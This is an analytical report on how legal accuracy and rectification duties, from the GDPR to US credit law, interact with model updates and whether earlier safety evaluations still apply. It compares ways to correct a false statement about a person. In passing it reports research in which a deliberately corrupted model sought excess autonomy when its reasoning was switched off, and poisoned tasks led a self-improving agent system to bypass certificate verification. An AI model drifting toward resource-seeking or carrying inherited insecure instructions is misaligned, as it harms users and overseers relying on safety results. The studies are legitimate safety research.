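# Legal accuracy duties, model updates and the validity of earlier safety evaluations

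## What a safety evaluation covers and why changing the model matters

Data protection law, AI law and product law all require developers, in different ways, to keep their AI systems' output accurate. Data protection law, for example, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, known as the right to rectification, and some complainants have asked regulators to order a developer to retrain its model. Developers also run safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or readiness to help someone build a weapon. Each evaluation tests one particular version of a model. A correction that produces a different version therefore raises the largely separate question of whether the earlier results are still informative about the model now in use.

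### Weights, versions and names

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which adjusts them step by step to improve the model's output. One fixed set of trained weights is a model version. Even brief further training changes the weights and so creates a different version, whether or not the product's name changes. The public usually uses a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), filters that screen inputs and outputs, and often a search function and other tools.

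A provider can alter any part of this after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. The model layer covers new weights, including old weights stored at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. The system layer covers prompts, filters, document search, tools and the routing rules that decide which model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between what chatbot users get and what programmers get through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model.

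Any of these changes can happen without a change in the model's name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed set of weights. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the API name `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on 24 June 2026. It moved the alias again on 7 October and told programmers to expect regular updates. That autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* also listed faster responses, better use of tools and several agents working in parallel as updates to "GPT-6 Pro", whose name did not change. OpenAI did not specify in the entry whether the weights had changed.

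Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the opposite practice. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model ID has belonged to one set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. But Anthropic adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the candidates the model has scored) can change while the weights stay the same, and that users occasionally notice small differences. So even a developer that never reassigns a model name to new weights may serve a slightly different system from the one it tested.

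Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published quantitative safety results, and none offered outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one evaluated. They use GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's safety document reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the document does not specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the evaluated model. It stated that it had evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Regulators and customers therefore have to trust that the model they are using is the one that was evaluated. This doesn't show that an evaluation is no longer valid, since the developer may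 know which weights it tested.

### What a result is evidence about

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 of 100 requests for help making a weapon. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks evaluators to record five things before anyone relies on such a number: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The object here is one model version with its prompt and filters. The population is defined by the rule the testers used to write or pick the 100 requests. The conditions include the available tools and the sampling settings. The outcome is refusal as judged by a particular scorer, which is not quite the same as absence of harm. The period covers the test date and the version running then. The 98% is an observation about that combination, and applying it to any other is an inference that needs support.

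The conditions of a safety evaluation can change its result, as Kaplan (2026) shows in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, three quarters of them subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needed. The model can reason step by step before it answers, and operators can switch this off. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. On medical questions held back from training, the share of harmful answers rose from 2% to 42% when reasoning was switched off, although the weights were identical. Kaplan used two small models and induced the fault on purpose, so we can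 infer little about commercial products from the size of the gap, but the results are enough to show that a model that passes an evaluation with reasoning on may not pass with reasoning off.

Ordinary ability scores also depend on the setting, and more thinking does not always raise them. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on a visual reasoning test at the "high" thinking level but 28.0% at the more intensive "xhigh" level.

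Instructions can change a system's behaviour as much as settings can. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system of AI agents that could edit its own working methods. Poisoned practice tasks led the system to write itself a standing instruction to bypass HTTPS certificate verification, which confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

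Applying a result to a later version therefore requires an argument that the change could not have affected what the test measured, or could have affected it only slightly. Reynolds is firm that a shared product name is not enough. Shared training isn't enough either, since two versions can have most of it in common and still behave differently. However, an update calls into question only the parts of the case that it affects. The developer can usually reuse the task definitions and scoring rules, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the tested build has changed materially.

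Occasionally, a developer can come close to proving that an old evaluation still applies. If the developer has only added an output filter, it can run every stored answer from the evaluation through the filter. If the filter neither blocks nor alters any of them, those answers would have earned the same score with the filter in place. This check doesn't work when the weights change, because every answer is then computed differently. The developer must instead rely on what researchers know about similar changes, or rerun at least part of the evaluation.

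### Void, weakened and outdated results

The word "invalid", which people tend to use for an old evaluation after an update, is too broad to distinguish three cases. A result is *void* for a new version if nothing supports applying it to that version. It is *weakened* if some support remains, for example because the developer made a small change by a method whose side effects are fairly well known and a partial rerun found no problems. It is *outdated* if the model is unchanged but the tests or the world have changed. For example, attackers may have found a new phrasing that gets around refusals, or evaluators may have learned that the old questions were too easy.

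An outdated result is still true of what it measured, but that is no longer enough to answer what people want to know. Even if a developer kept its model unchanged and refused every request for correction to keep its evaluations valid, they would still become outdated.

Whether an update voids an earlier result or only weakens it also depends on what the evaluation measured. Training on a few hundred corrected biographies is unlikely to teach a model virology, so an earlier finding that it lacked dangerous knowledge of viruses might still hold, though with less confidence. An earlier finding that it refused dangerous requests is less secure, because training even on harmless material can make a model less likely to refuse them.

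### The argument in four claims

The worry that accuracy law undermines safety testing rests on a chain of reasoning that people seldom write out in full:

1. The law requires AI systems to be accurate.
2. Accuracy requires changing the model.
3. Changing the model alters other behaviour.
4. Earlier safety evaluations then no longer hold.

Any of these four claims might be false, but even if all four are true in some sense, the conclusion might not follow. Reynolds' main thesis is that separately supported inferences don't automatically make a supported chain, because the conclusion of one may not be the premise that the next requires. The links between these claims look doubtful. The accuracy in claim 1 might be a property of the statements that reach the public, while claim 2 requires it to be a property of the weights; a filter could make the statements accurate without changing the weights.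 "Other behaviour" in claim 3 might mean only tone or arithmetic scores, whereas claim 4 requires a change in something that a safety evaluation measured. "No longer hold" covers both void and weakened results, though a void result calls for a complete new test and a weakened one may need only an afternoon's checking.

### A false conviction

Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a private person has a criminal conviction when someone asks about her by name, and she complains. The developer ran its safety evaluations on the current version before launch, and it can now do one of three things.

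Update A is an output block, a filter outside the model that stops the statement from reaching users. The model's weights don't change, so it would produce the same sentence again if someone removed the filter. But the system has changed, and an over-broad filter could also block answers that were counted in the earlier tests. The developer can check for this by running its stored answers through the filter.

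Update B is a fine-tune, which means the existing model is trained further on a comparatively small set of examples. Here the examples are questions about the complainant paired with correct answers. The product will probably keep its name, but the fine-tuned model is a new version, and applying any evaluation result from the old weights to it requires an argument that the result still holds.

With update C, the developer ships a new version trained on refreshed data, which changes far more than one woman's record. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the training data cutoff, which is the date the training material runs up to, from an earlier reliable knowledge cutoff, which is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. Moving both dates forward changes what a model has learned about many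 subjects. It also might not resolve the complaint, because the conviction was never outdated information that newer documents would correct.

### How often models change anyway

Developers often replace their models for reasons unrelated to complaints. In autumn 2026, for example, Google introduced four models in seven weeks. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model of a new generation on 30 September, and a second post with the same title (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) opened it to everyone on 13 October. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* date the general release of Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. Neon followed Carbon by eight days, and the advantages Artificial Analysis found were one extra point on a general index of ability, a cost per task about 17% lower and a time per task about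 40% shorter.

Google's competitors released new models about as quickly. Schenck (2026) noted in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had arrived in the few days before Argon was announced. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT on 9 July, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and had announced GPT-6.1 Terra by 26 October, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Customers also make new versions through fine-tuning, which Google Cloud made generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, with an option for continuous tuning.

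Compared with this, requests for rectification are a minor source of new versions. On Google's schedule, the developer in the conviction case would have shipped something like update C within weeks even if nobody had complained, and would still have had to ask whether its old evaluations applied. Legal pressure may, however, lead to more small corrections to an existing model under an unchanged name. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of their nine providers documented substantial re-evaluation on major releases, while only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. A single rater scored the providers, with a co-author auditing the evidence, and the scores reflect only what companies publish, not how much testing they do in private. Still, a fine-tune that corrects one person's record might well be released without the fresh safety results that usually accompany a new flagship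 model.

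## Establishing what accuracy law requires, and by when

The argument began with the claims that the law requires AI systems to be accurate and that accuracy requires changing the model. The first claim is roughly true, although laws differ over who must be accurate and about what. Whether the second is true depends on the wording of each law. Deadlines also matter, because a developer with a month to correct an error has less time to rerun safety evaluations than one with no fixed date.

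### The duties in the GDPR

In Europe, the woman with the invented conviction would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (any information about an identifiable person). For a public chatbot, the controller is normally the developer.

The duty in Article 5(1)(d) applies whether or not anyone complains. Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purpose it uses them for. Article 16 gives a person the right to have inaccurate data about her rectified "without undue delay". Under Article 12(3), the controller has one month to tell her what it has done about her request. It can take two further months if the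 requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell her so and explain why within the first month.

The month is a time limit for reporting back. The correction itself is due without undue delay, which could be sooner than a month if the developer can add a filter in a day, or later if it has good reasons. Article 18 also lets the woman demand that the controller restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks them. A developer could comply by blocking the statement at once and choosing a lasting correction afterwards.

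None of these articles mentions models or weights. Rectification is simple in a customer database because the company can correct one record, and later lookups will return the corrected data. A language model has no entry for the woman that an engineer could find and correct.

### Three complaints about ChatGPT

People who have complained about ChatGPT have asked for different corrections. In April 2024 the Vienna privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said OpenAI had refused to rectify or erase the date, saying that correction was impossible. noyb asked the regulator to investigate what OpenAI does to keep personal data accurate.

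The complaint then moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. The noyb case log *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending around December 2025.

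The second complaint concerns a much worse error. A Norwegian man, unknown to the public and with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence, but it gave his home town and number of sons correctly. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. The Irish commission has led this case too since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in about November 2026.

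This complaint is the clearest attempt to turn an accuracy duty into a duty to change weights, and the regulator has the power to grant it. The GDPR leaves the method of compliance open, but Article 58(2)(d) allows an authority to order a controller to comply in a specified manner and within a specified period. However, the authority's measures must be necessary and proportionate, and noyb acknowledges that OpenAI has since released a model with web search, which may be less likely to repeat the statement. If the public no longer sees the statement, it is harder to justify ordering OpenAI to fine-tune the model.

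The third complainant, in Poland, wanted almost the opposite. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Poland ChatGPT faces complaint for alleged privacy violations*, he asked OpenAI to correct false statements about him. OpenAI first blocked requests that mentioned him, which he had not wanted, and later told him that it could not correct the errors. He argued that OpenAI should build a filter that checks ChatGPT's answers against a database of corrected results. Such a filter would correct the statements without changing the model's weights. Newman (2025), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, reported that in May 2025 the president of the Polish authority expected a decision within weeks. No outcome appears to have become public.

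An Irish settlement gives some idea of what a regulator may accept, although it concerned access to data and an objection to training rather than accuracy. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 which of their data it had used. OpenAI replied that its training data have no index for finding everything about one individual, and that searching for the person's verified email address had found nothing. It undertook to filter their verified data out of future training runs, but did not undertake to alter any model already in service. The commission closed the case in May 2025, after the complainant stopped replying.

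That was 23 months after the original request, compared with the one-month limit in Article 12(3). That limit runs from the day the developer receives a request, but a regulator's order may come years later, when the model that made the error is no longer in use.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

The legal case for changing the weights is stronger if the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority denied that they do in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them, so storing a model does not amount to storing personal data. On this view, a person can demand rectification of a system's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself.

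The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a less categorical position in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract those data from it, or obtain them through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities have to decide this model by model. Veale, Binns and Edwards had already argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that some models might count as personal data, because attackers can reconstruct training examples from them or work out whose records they were trained on.

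An invented conviction fits poorly into this debate. The Board's test concerns extracting training data from a model, and no training document stated that the woman had a conviction. Her name may be recoverable from the weights, but the conviction arguably doesn't exist until the model writes the sentence. However, the weights make that sentence likely whenever someone asks about her, and she may reasonably not care whether that legally counts as storage.

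The dispute makes only a limited difference to her, because both sides accept that a sentence about a named person is personal data once the chatbot has produced it. The developer therefore has to correct the output either way. If the weights also contain her data, she can argue that the developer must correct those too, but Article 5(1)(d) requires only reasonable steps. It would be hard to argue that retraining a large model is a reasonable step when a filter already blocks the sentence. The argument would be stronger if the filter kept failing, or if the developer gave the unfiltered model to other companies.

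### Whether a probable answer can be inaccurate

Developers could also argue that a chatbot predicts plausible text and does not assert facts. This defence relies on judging the accuracy of data by its purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the script's purpose is to record what the candidate knew. If a chatbot's purpose is to write plausible sentences, a false but plausible sentence might likewise be accurate for that purpose.

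The analogy fails because an examiner knows that a script may be wrong and reads it to find out, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant wants to learn about the tenant. In its 2024 report, the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce accepted that the training produces a probabilistic system that may invent things, but noted that users are likely to take its answers as factual, and concluded that the accuracy principle still applies. It added that warning users about errors is useful but not enough to comply. noyb goes further and reads OpenAI's own warnings as an admission that its model cannot comply.

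noyb's reading would make every current language model unlawful in Europe, since all of them sometimes produce false statements about people. The duty to take reasonable steps doesn't go that far. It does mean that a developer who knows about a specific false statement and leaves it in place is in a much weaker position than one whose model made an error nobody had reported.

### The annulled Italian fine

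Italy's 15 million euro fine on OpenAI, imposed in November 2024, sets no precedent on what accuracy law requires, because accuracy was not among the infringements. The Italian authority fined the company for failing to report a data breach, training without an established legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice, lacking age checks and failing to run an information campaign that the authority had ordered.

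On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Italian authority's decision against OpenAI without ruling on its substance. OpenAI had raised ten grounds, and the court decided the case on the first, that the authority lacked jurisdiction. Ireland had become the lead authority on 15 February 2024, during the Italian proceedings, and the court held that Italy should then have transferred the case. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, but the court found no legal basis for treating them separately. The authority had already taken the decision off its website by the time of the ruling, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

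The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish commission to take up the substance of the case (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The judgment therefore neither supports nor undermines the idea that the GDPR can force a developer to retrain a model, but it makes Ireland more likely to decide the question in OpenAI's case.

### What Canada's regulators found on accuracy

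Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta did reach the merits, publishing joint findings on 6 May 2026 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises each regulator's conclusions.

The four laws set different accuracy requirements. The federal act, PIPEDA, requires personal information to be as accurate, complete and up to date as is necessary for its purpose. Alberta requires a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. British Columbia requires that effort only if the organisation is likely to use the information to make a decision about the person or disclose it to another organisation. Quebec's duty applies only to information used to make a decision about the person.

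OpenAI had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. Its internal tests covered subjects such as history, mathematics and code. GPT-4 scored about 70% to 80% on them, on average 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. When the regulators asked for figures on personal information, OpenAI cited an outside study that found a 3% hallucination rate, but that study tested how faithfully models summarise a document they are given. The regulators also found that the warning on ChatGPT's page was small, grey and far from the answer, and that users often had no sources to check.

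From this, the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules, though British Columbia's finding covered only outputs that had been used in a decision about someone or sent to another organisation. Quebec's regulator made no finding, because the evidence did not show that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners expressly did not require outputs to be completely accurate. They reasoned that an error in a wedding speech matters less than one in the assessment of a housing application, so users need to know how reliable the answers are before deciding how to use them.

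OpenAI's breach was therefore largely a failure to measure accuracy and inform users, which it could fix without changing the model's weights. Several of the measures it offered were of this kind, including tests it had begun publishing of its models' accuracy about people. On one of these, PersonQA, its models scored between 15.5% and 70% without web access, averaging 41%. For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI reported a different test, in which 3.7% of the claims in short biographies were wrong without web access and 1.0% with it. The two tests are not comparable, so the improvement is probably smaller than the figures suggest, and accuracy about notable people is weak evidence of accuracy about private individuals. The federal commissioner nonetheless took the newer results as support for OpenAI's claim that errors had become rarer.

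An accuracy duty of this kind creates its own need for re-evaluation, because users need a new accuracy figure whenever the developer replaces the model.

### What they accepted as a correction

The same regulators looked at how OpenAI handles individual requests. OpenAI first checks that the information relates to the person asking and that the model produces it, then weighs the case, including whether the person is a public figure. OpenAI told the regulators that if the statement is false, it may try to fine-tune the model. If that does not work, it puts the person's name or other verified details on a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about that person.

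The regulators accepted that blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction", since no one could guarantee that a model would never produce a given falsehood again. They still found that OpenAI had broken the correction rules, partly because it neither corrected nor blocked information it could not link to the requester. Someone with a common name could be unable to get a false statement corrected or blocked because OpenAI could not tell which namesake it was about.

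OpenAI has since added two measures. After a correction request, it can steer the model to search the web before answering prompts about the person concerned. For public figures, it can also block a single detail without blocking other answers. The federal commissioner decided that these and OpenAI's other measures gave people an adequate way to have outputs corrected, and declared the correction complaint "conditionally resolved". Quebec's regulator reached the same conclusion on individual rights, and neither regulator required OpenAI to fine-tune a model.

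In their preliminary report, the regulators had gone further and recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that they would no longer use or disclose Canadians' data collected without consent, or else demonstrate why this was impossible. OpenAI replied that it was not feasible, because each training step builds on all the earlier ones and the influence of a single document spreads through billions of weights. The recommendation was based on consent, which may be an easier ground than inaccuracy if a regulator ever orders a developer to remove data from the weights, because a developer can use a filter to hide false statements but not to obtain missing consent.

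### Retirement of the old models

The regulators did not have to pursue the point, partly because OpenAI told them it had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT's current models with a new tool that masks personal details in the training data. The federal commissioner relied on this in finding the whole matter conditionally resolved, and considered that retiring the old models had in effect ended their overbroad use of personal information.

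So the weights did change, because OpenAI replaced its models in the ordinary course. It was not ordered to alter an existing model. The regulators did not assess the later models, and the federal conclusion rests heavily on OpenAI's own account of its new measures.

OpenAI also gave several undertakings for the months after publication:

- It would publish and promote a Canadian blog post on its privacy practices when the findings came out, with a link to its article on whether ChatGPT tells the truth.
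- Within three months, it would explain its training sources more fully and warn signed-out users, before their first message, that it may use their chats for training.
- Within six months, it would make exported data easier to read, report on its controls over retired datasets, and test a protective measure for the minor relatives of public figures.
- It would send the regulators quarterly reports until it had met every commitment.

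None of these requires a correction to an existing model's knowledge.

British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for data scraped from the web, and they left that part of the complaint unresolved. Quebec left both consent and retention unresolved. These disagreements could matter a great deal to OpenAI, but improving the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers would not settle them.

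### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The GDPR and Canadian privacy law protect individuals from false information about themselves, while Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers a system's overall performance. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those intended for screening job applicants or scoring creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must ensure that the system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must also declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

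Suppose a recruitment tool has a declared accuracy of 94% on a stated test. Wrongly rejecting one applicant does not show that the tool has fallen short of that figure, which allows for some errors. The applicant may still have a claim under the GDPR if the tool used false information about her. If the tool's accuracy fell to 85% as job titles and qualifications changed, the provider would probably have to act, even if no one had asked for a correction.

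Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and customers. Retraining is one way to restore conformity, but the provider could also narrow the tool's permitted use, change its filters or switch it off. If a national authority finds that a system presenting a risk breaks the rules, the authority can set a deadline of at most 15 working days for corrective action. Whether the repair counts as a substantial modification, and so requires a new conformity assessment, is a separate legal question.

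These duties do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even after those dates, Article 15 would not normally cover a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction, unless its provider intended it for a high-risk use.

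### China's reference to further training

China comes closest to requiring model changes by law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also rectify the problem through measures such as "model optimisation training", and report to the authorities.

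Only unlawful content triggers the duty, and this is a narrower category than inaccurate content. A wrong date for a battle would not normally qualify, but an invented criminal conviction might, because the measures forbid content that infringes a person's reputation. A separate provision calls for providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, but it does not prescribe a method.

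The April 2023 draft was stricter. Besides filtering, it would have required providers to take steps within three months, through optimisation training or similar means, to prevent the same content from recurring. The final text dropped the three-month deadline and kept only "promptly". Its phrase "such as" also allows other remedies. Still, a developer that answers a Chinese regulator with a filter alone has a weaker textual argument than it would in Europe, because the measures list training as a further step after stopping and removing the content.

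### Disputes over US credit reports

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act has a much firmer timetable but a narrower scope. It applies to consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it to lenders, landlords, employers and others who make decisions about them. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" in its reports. If someone disputes an item, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate free of charge, plus up to 15 more if the person sends further relevant information in that time. It must promptly delete or modify anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify, and have procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing.

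A general chatbot is unlikely to count as a consumer reporting agency just because it answers questions about people. A company that used a language model to write tenant-screening reports could well be one. It would then have to ensure that the false conviction did not return in the next report. Correcting its database might not be enough, because the model could generate the conviction again, but the company could restrict the model to verified records and check each report before sending it. The statute regulates the report and the file, so a company can comply without changing the model's weights.

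An agency must remove a disputed item that it cannot verify, even if nobody has proved the item false. A sentence that a model made up has no source to verify it, so if someone disputed it, the agency would have to remove it within the time limit.

### Liability for missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products, which expressly include software. It does not create a general duty to be accurate. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

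Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect results from a lack of software updates needed to maintain safety, provided that updating was within the manufacturer's control. A company that sells a dosing assistant and learns that its advice about a medicine has become dangerous would take a serious legal risk by not updating the assistant. But the article also removes the defence for defects that an update causes, so a developer that rushes out a fine-tune and damages an important safeguard may be liable for the fine-tune.

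The directive sets no time limit for updates and, according to its recitals, does not itself oblige anyone to provide them. It also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. Someone whose reputation suffers from an invented criminal conviction would usually have to rely on another law.

### Known errors and general knowledge

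Most of these duties arise when someone finds an error. Keeping a model's knowledge current is a larger and less definite task, because facts change without anyone reporting them. It is also the task most likely to require regular retraining, so it matters which laws impose it.

| Law | Time limit once an error is known | Must information stay current? | Does the text name a change to the weights? |
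|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Without undue delay; reply within one month, extendable by two | Personal data, where necessary | No, but a regulator can specify the method |
| Canada's PIPEDA | Reply to a written request within 30 days, extendable by up to 30 | Personal data, as far as the purpose requires | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Immediately, once the provider has reason to think the system does not comply | Indirectly, through consistent performance | No |
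| China's Interim Measures | Promptly, for unlawful content | No express duty | Yes, as one possible measure |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Usually 30 days, extendable by 15 | Yes, for some public records | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Only as far as safety requires | No |

The US credit rules contain the most precise duty to stay current. If an agency supplies an employer with a public record that could count against an applicant, such as an arrest or a conviction, it must either notify the applicant at the time or maintain strict procedures to ensure the record is complete and up to date. "Up to date" means that the report gives the record's current status, so an arrest that ended in an acquittal must appear with the acquittal. No retraining schedule could reliably achieve this, because a court may change a record the day after training ends, so the agency has to look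 the record up.

PIPEDA prohibits organisations from routinely updating personal information unless their purpose requires it, although information in ongoing use should generally be accurate and up to date. The GDPR similarly requires updating only "where necessary". A chatbot may need a correction if it presents someone's former job as her current one, but may not if it makes clear that she held the job in 2024.

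For facts about the wider world, the law requires even less. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found only limited, sector-specific duties of truthfulness in EU law and proposed a new one. A general chatbot that lacks the result of last month's election does not break any of the laws in the table for that reason alone. The provider of a high-risk system, however, must keep up with changes that affect its declared performance, and the maker of a medical tool has a strong reason to keep up with changes that affect safety. Either can often do so by giving the model current documents when it answers, but a provider whose system relies on patterns learned in training may have no practical alternative to retraining it.

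## Choosing how to correct the error

Most accuracy laws let the developer choose how to correct an error. The developer can filter the model's finished answers, change what the model reads by adding instructions or search results, or change the weights through editing or training. Methods that leave the weights unchanged generally keep more of the earlier safety evaluations valid, but they can introduce new risks.

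### Blocking the output

Suppose the woman with the invented conviction is named Anna Berg. An output block might search each answer for her name near words such as "convicted" or "sentenced" and replace the answer with a refusal. A developer can write such a rule within hours and withdraw it just as quickly.

The rule checks the answer, so the wording of the question hardly matters. It catches a reply to "Who robbed the post office?" as well as one to "Who is Anna Berg?", provided her name appears in the reply. It misses a reply that calls her "the dentist you mentioned", spells her name in Cyrillic or describes the conviction in a language the rule doesn't cover. Any customer who uses the model without the filter also still gets the false sentence.

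A rule broad enough to catch every variant will also suppress true statements. If another Anna Berg was in fact convicted of defrauding tenants, the block could hide this from someone about to rent from her. Adding a birth date or home town to the rule protects answers about the namesake, but the rule then misses false statements that omit those details. OpenAI's narrower blocks for public figures, which suppress a single detail, don't solve this problem because they are narrowed by topic, not by person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada criticised OpenAI's refusal to act on information that it cannot link to the requester, but this refusal probably prevents some wrongful blocks.

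The block leaves the rest of the system as it was, so replaying the stored evaluation answers can show which earlier results it affects.

### Changing the instructions

The developer could instead add a line to the system prompt, such as an instruction not to mention a private person's criminal record without citing a source. This can take effect within minutes. It also covers wordings and languages that nobody thought to list, because the model responds to the line's meaning rather than to a fixed set of words. But the model may not follow the line every time, and may follow it less reliably in a long conversation or when a user is determined to get around it.

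A general instruction protects even people who have never complained. One that names Anna Berg would put her name and the accusation into every conversation, where a user might get the model to repeat them. Thousands of such lines would also take a lot of computation because, as Hernández-Lobato (2026) points out in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, a model has to reread its whole prompt on every request.

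Adding a line about criminal records to the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged but alters the input to every answer, so replaying stored answers doesn't work. Dangerous-capability tests that the developer ran without a system prompt are unaffected. The results of refusal tests that used the old prompt are less certain to hold, since the new line might make the model more or less cautious on related subjects.

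### Looking the answer up

With retrieval, the system searches for documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model along with the question. A corrected document takes effect as soon as the search index includes it, so retrieval suits facts that change often. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval and other ways of updating a model. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024, and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers. Retrieval could outperform methods for editing a model's stored facts, and so could repeated fine-tuning combined with merging the weights of several versions. However, retrieval requires more computation for each answer and works less well on questions that require combining two facts.

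Rewording a question or changing its language causes trouble only if the search then finds different documents. An invented conviction is harder to correct with search, because usually no web page states that a private person has *no* criminal record. The search may find nothing, or find the namesake, and the model may then answer from its weights. The developer could keep its own database of corrections for the system to check, much as the Polish complainant proposed, but the error could return whenever the system skipped the lookup.

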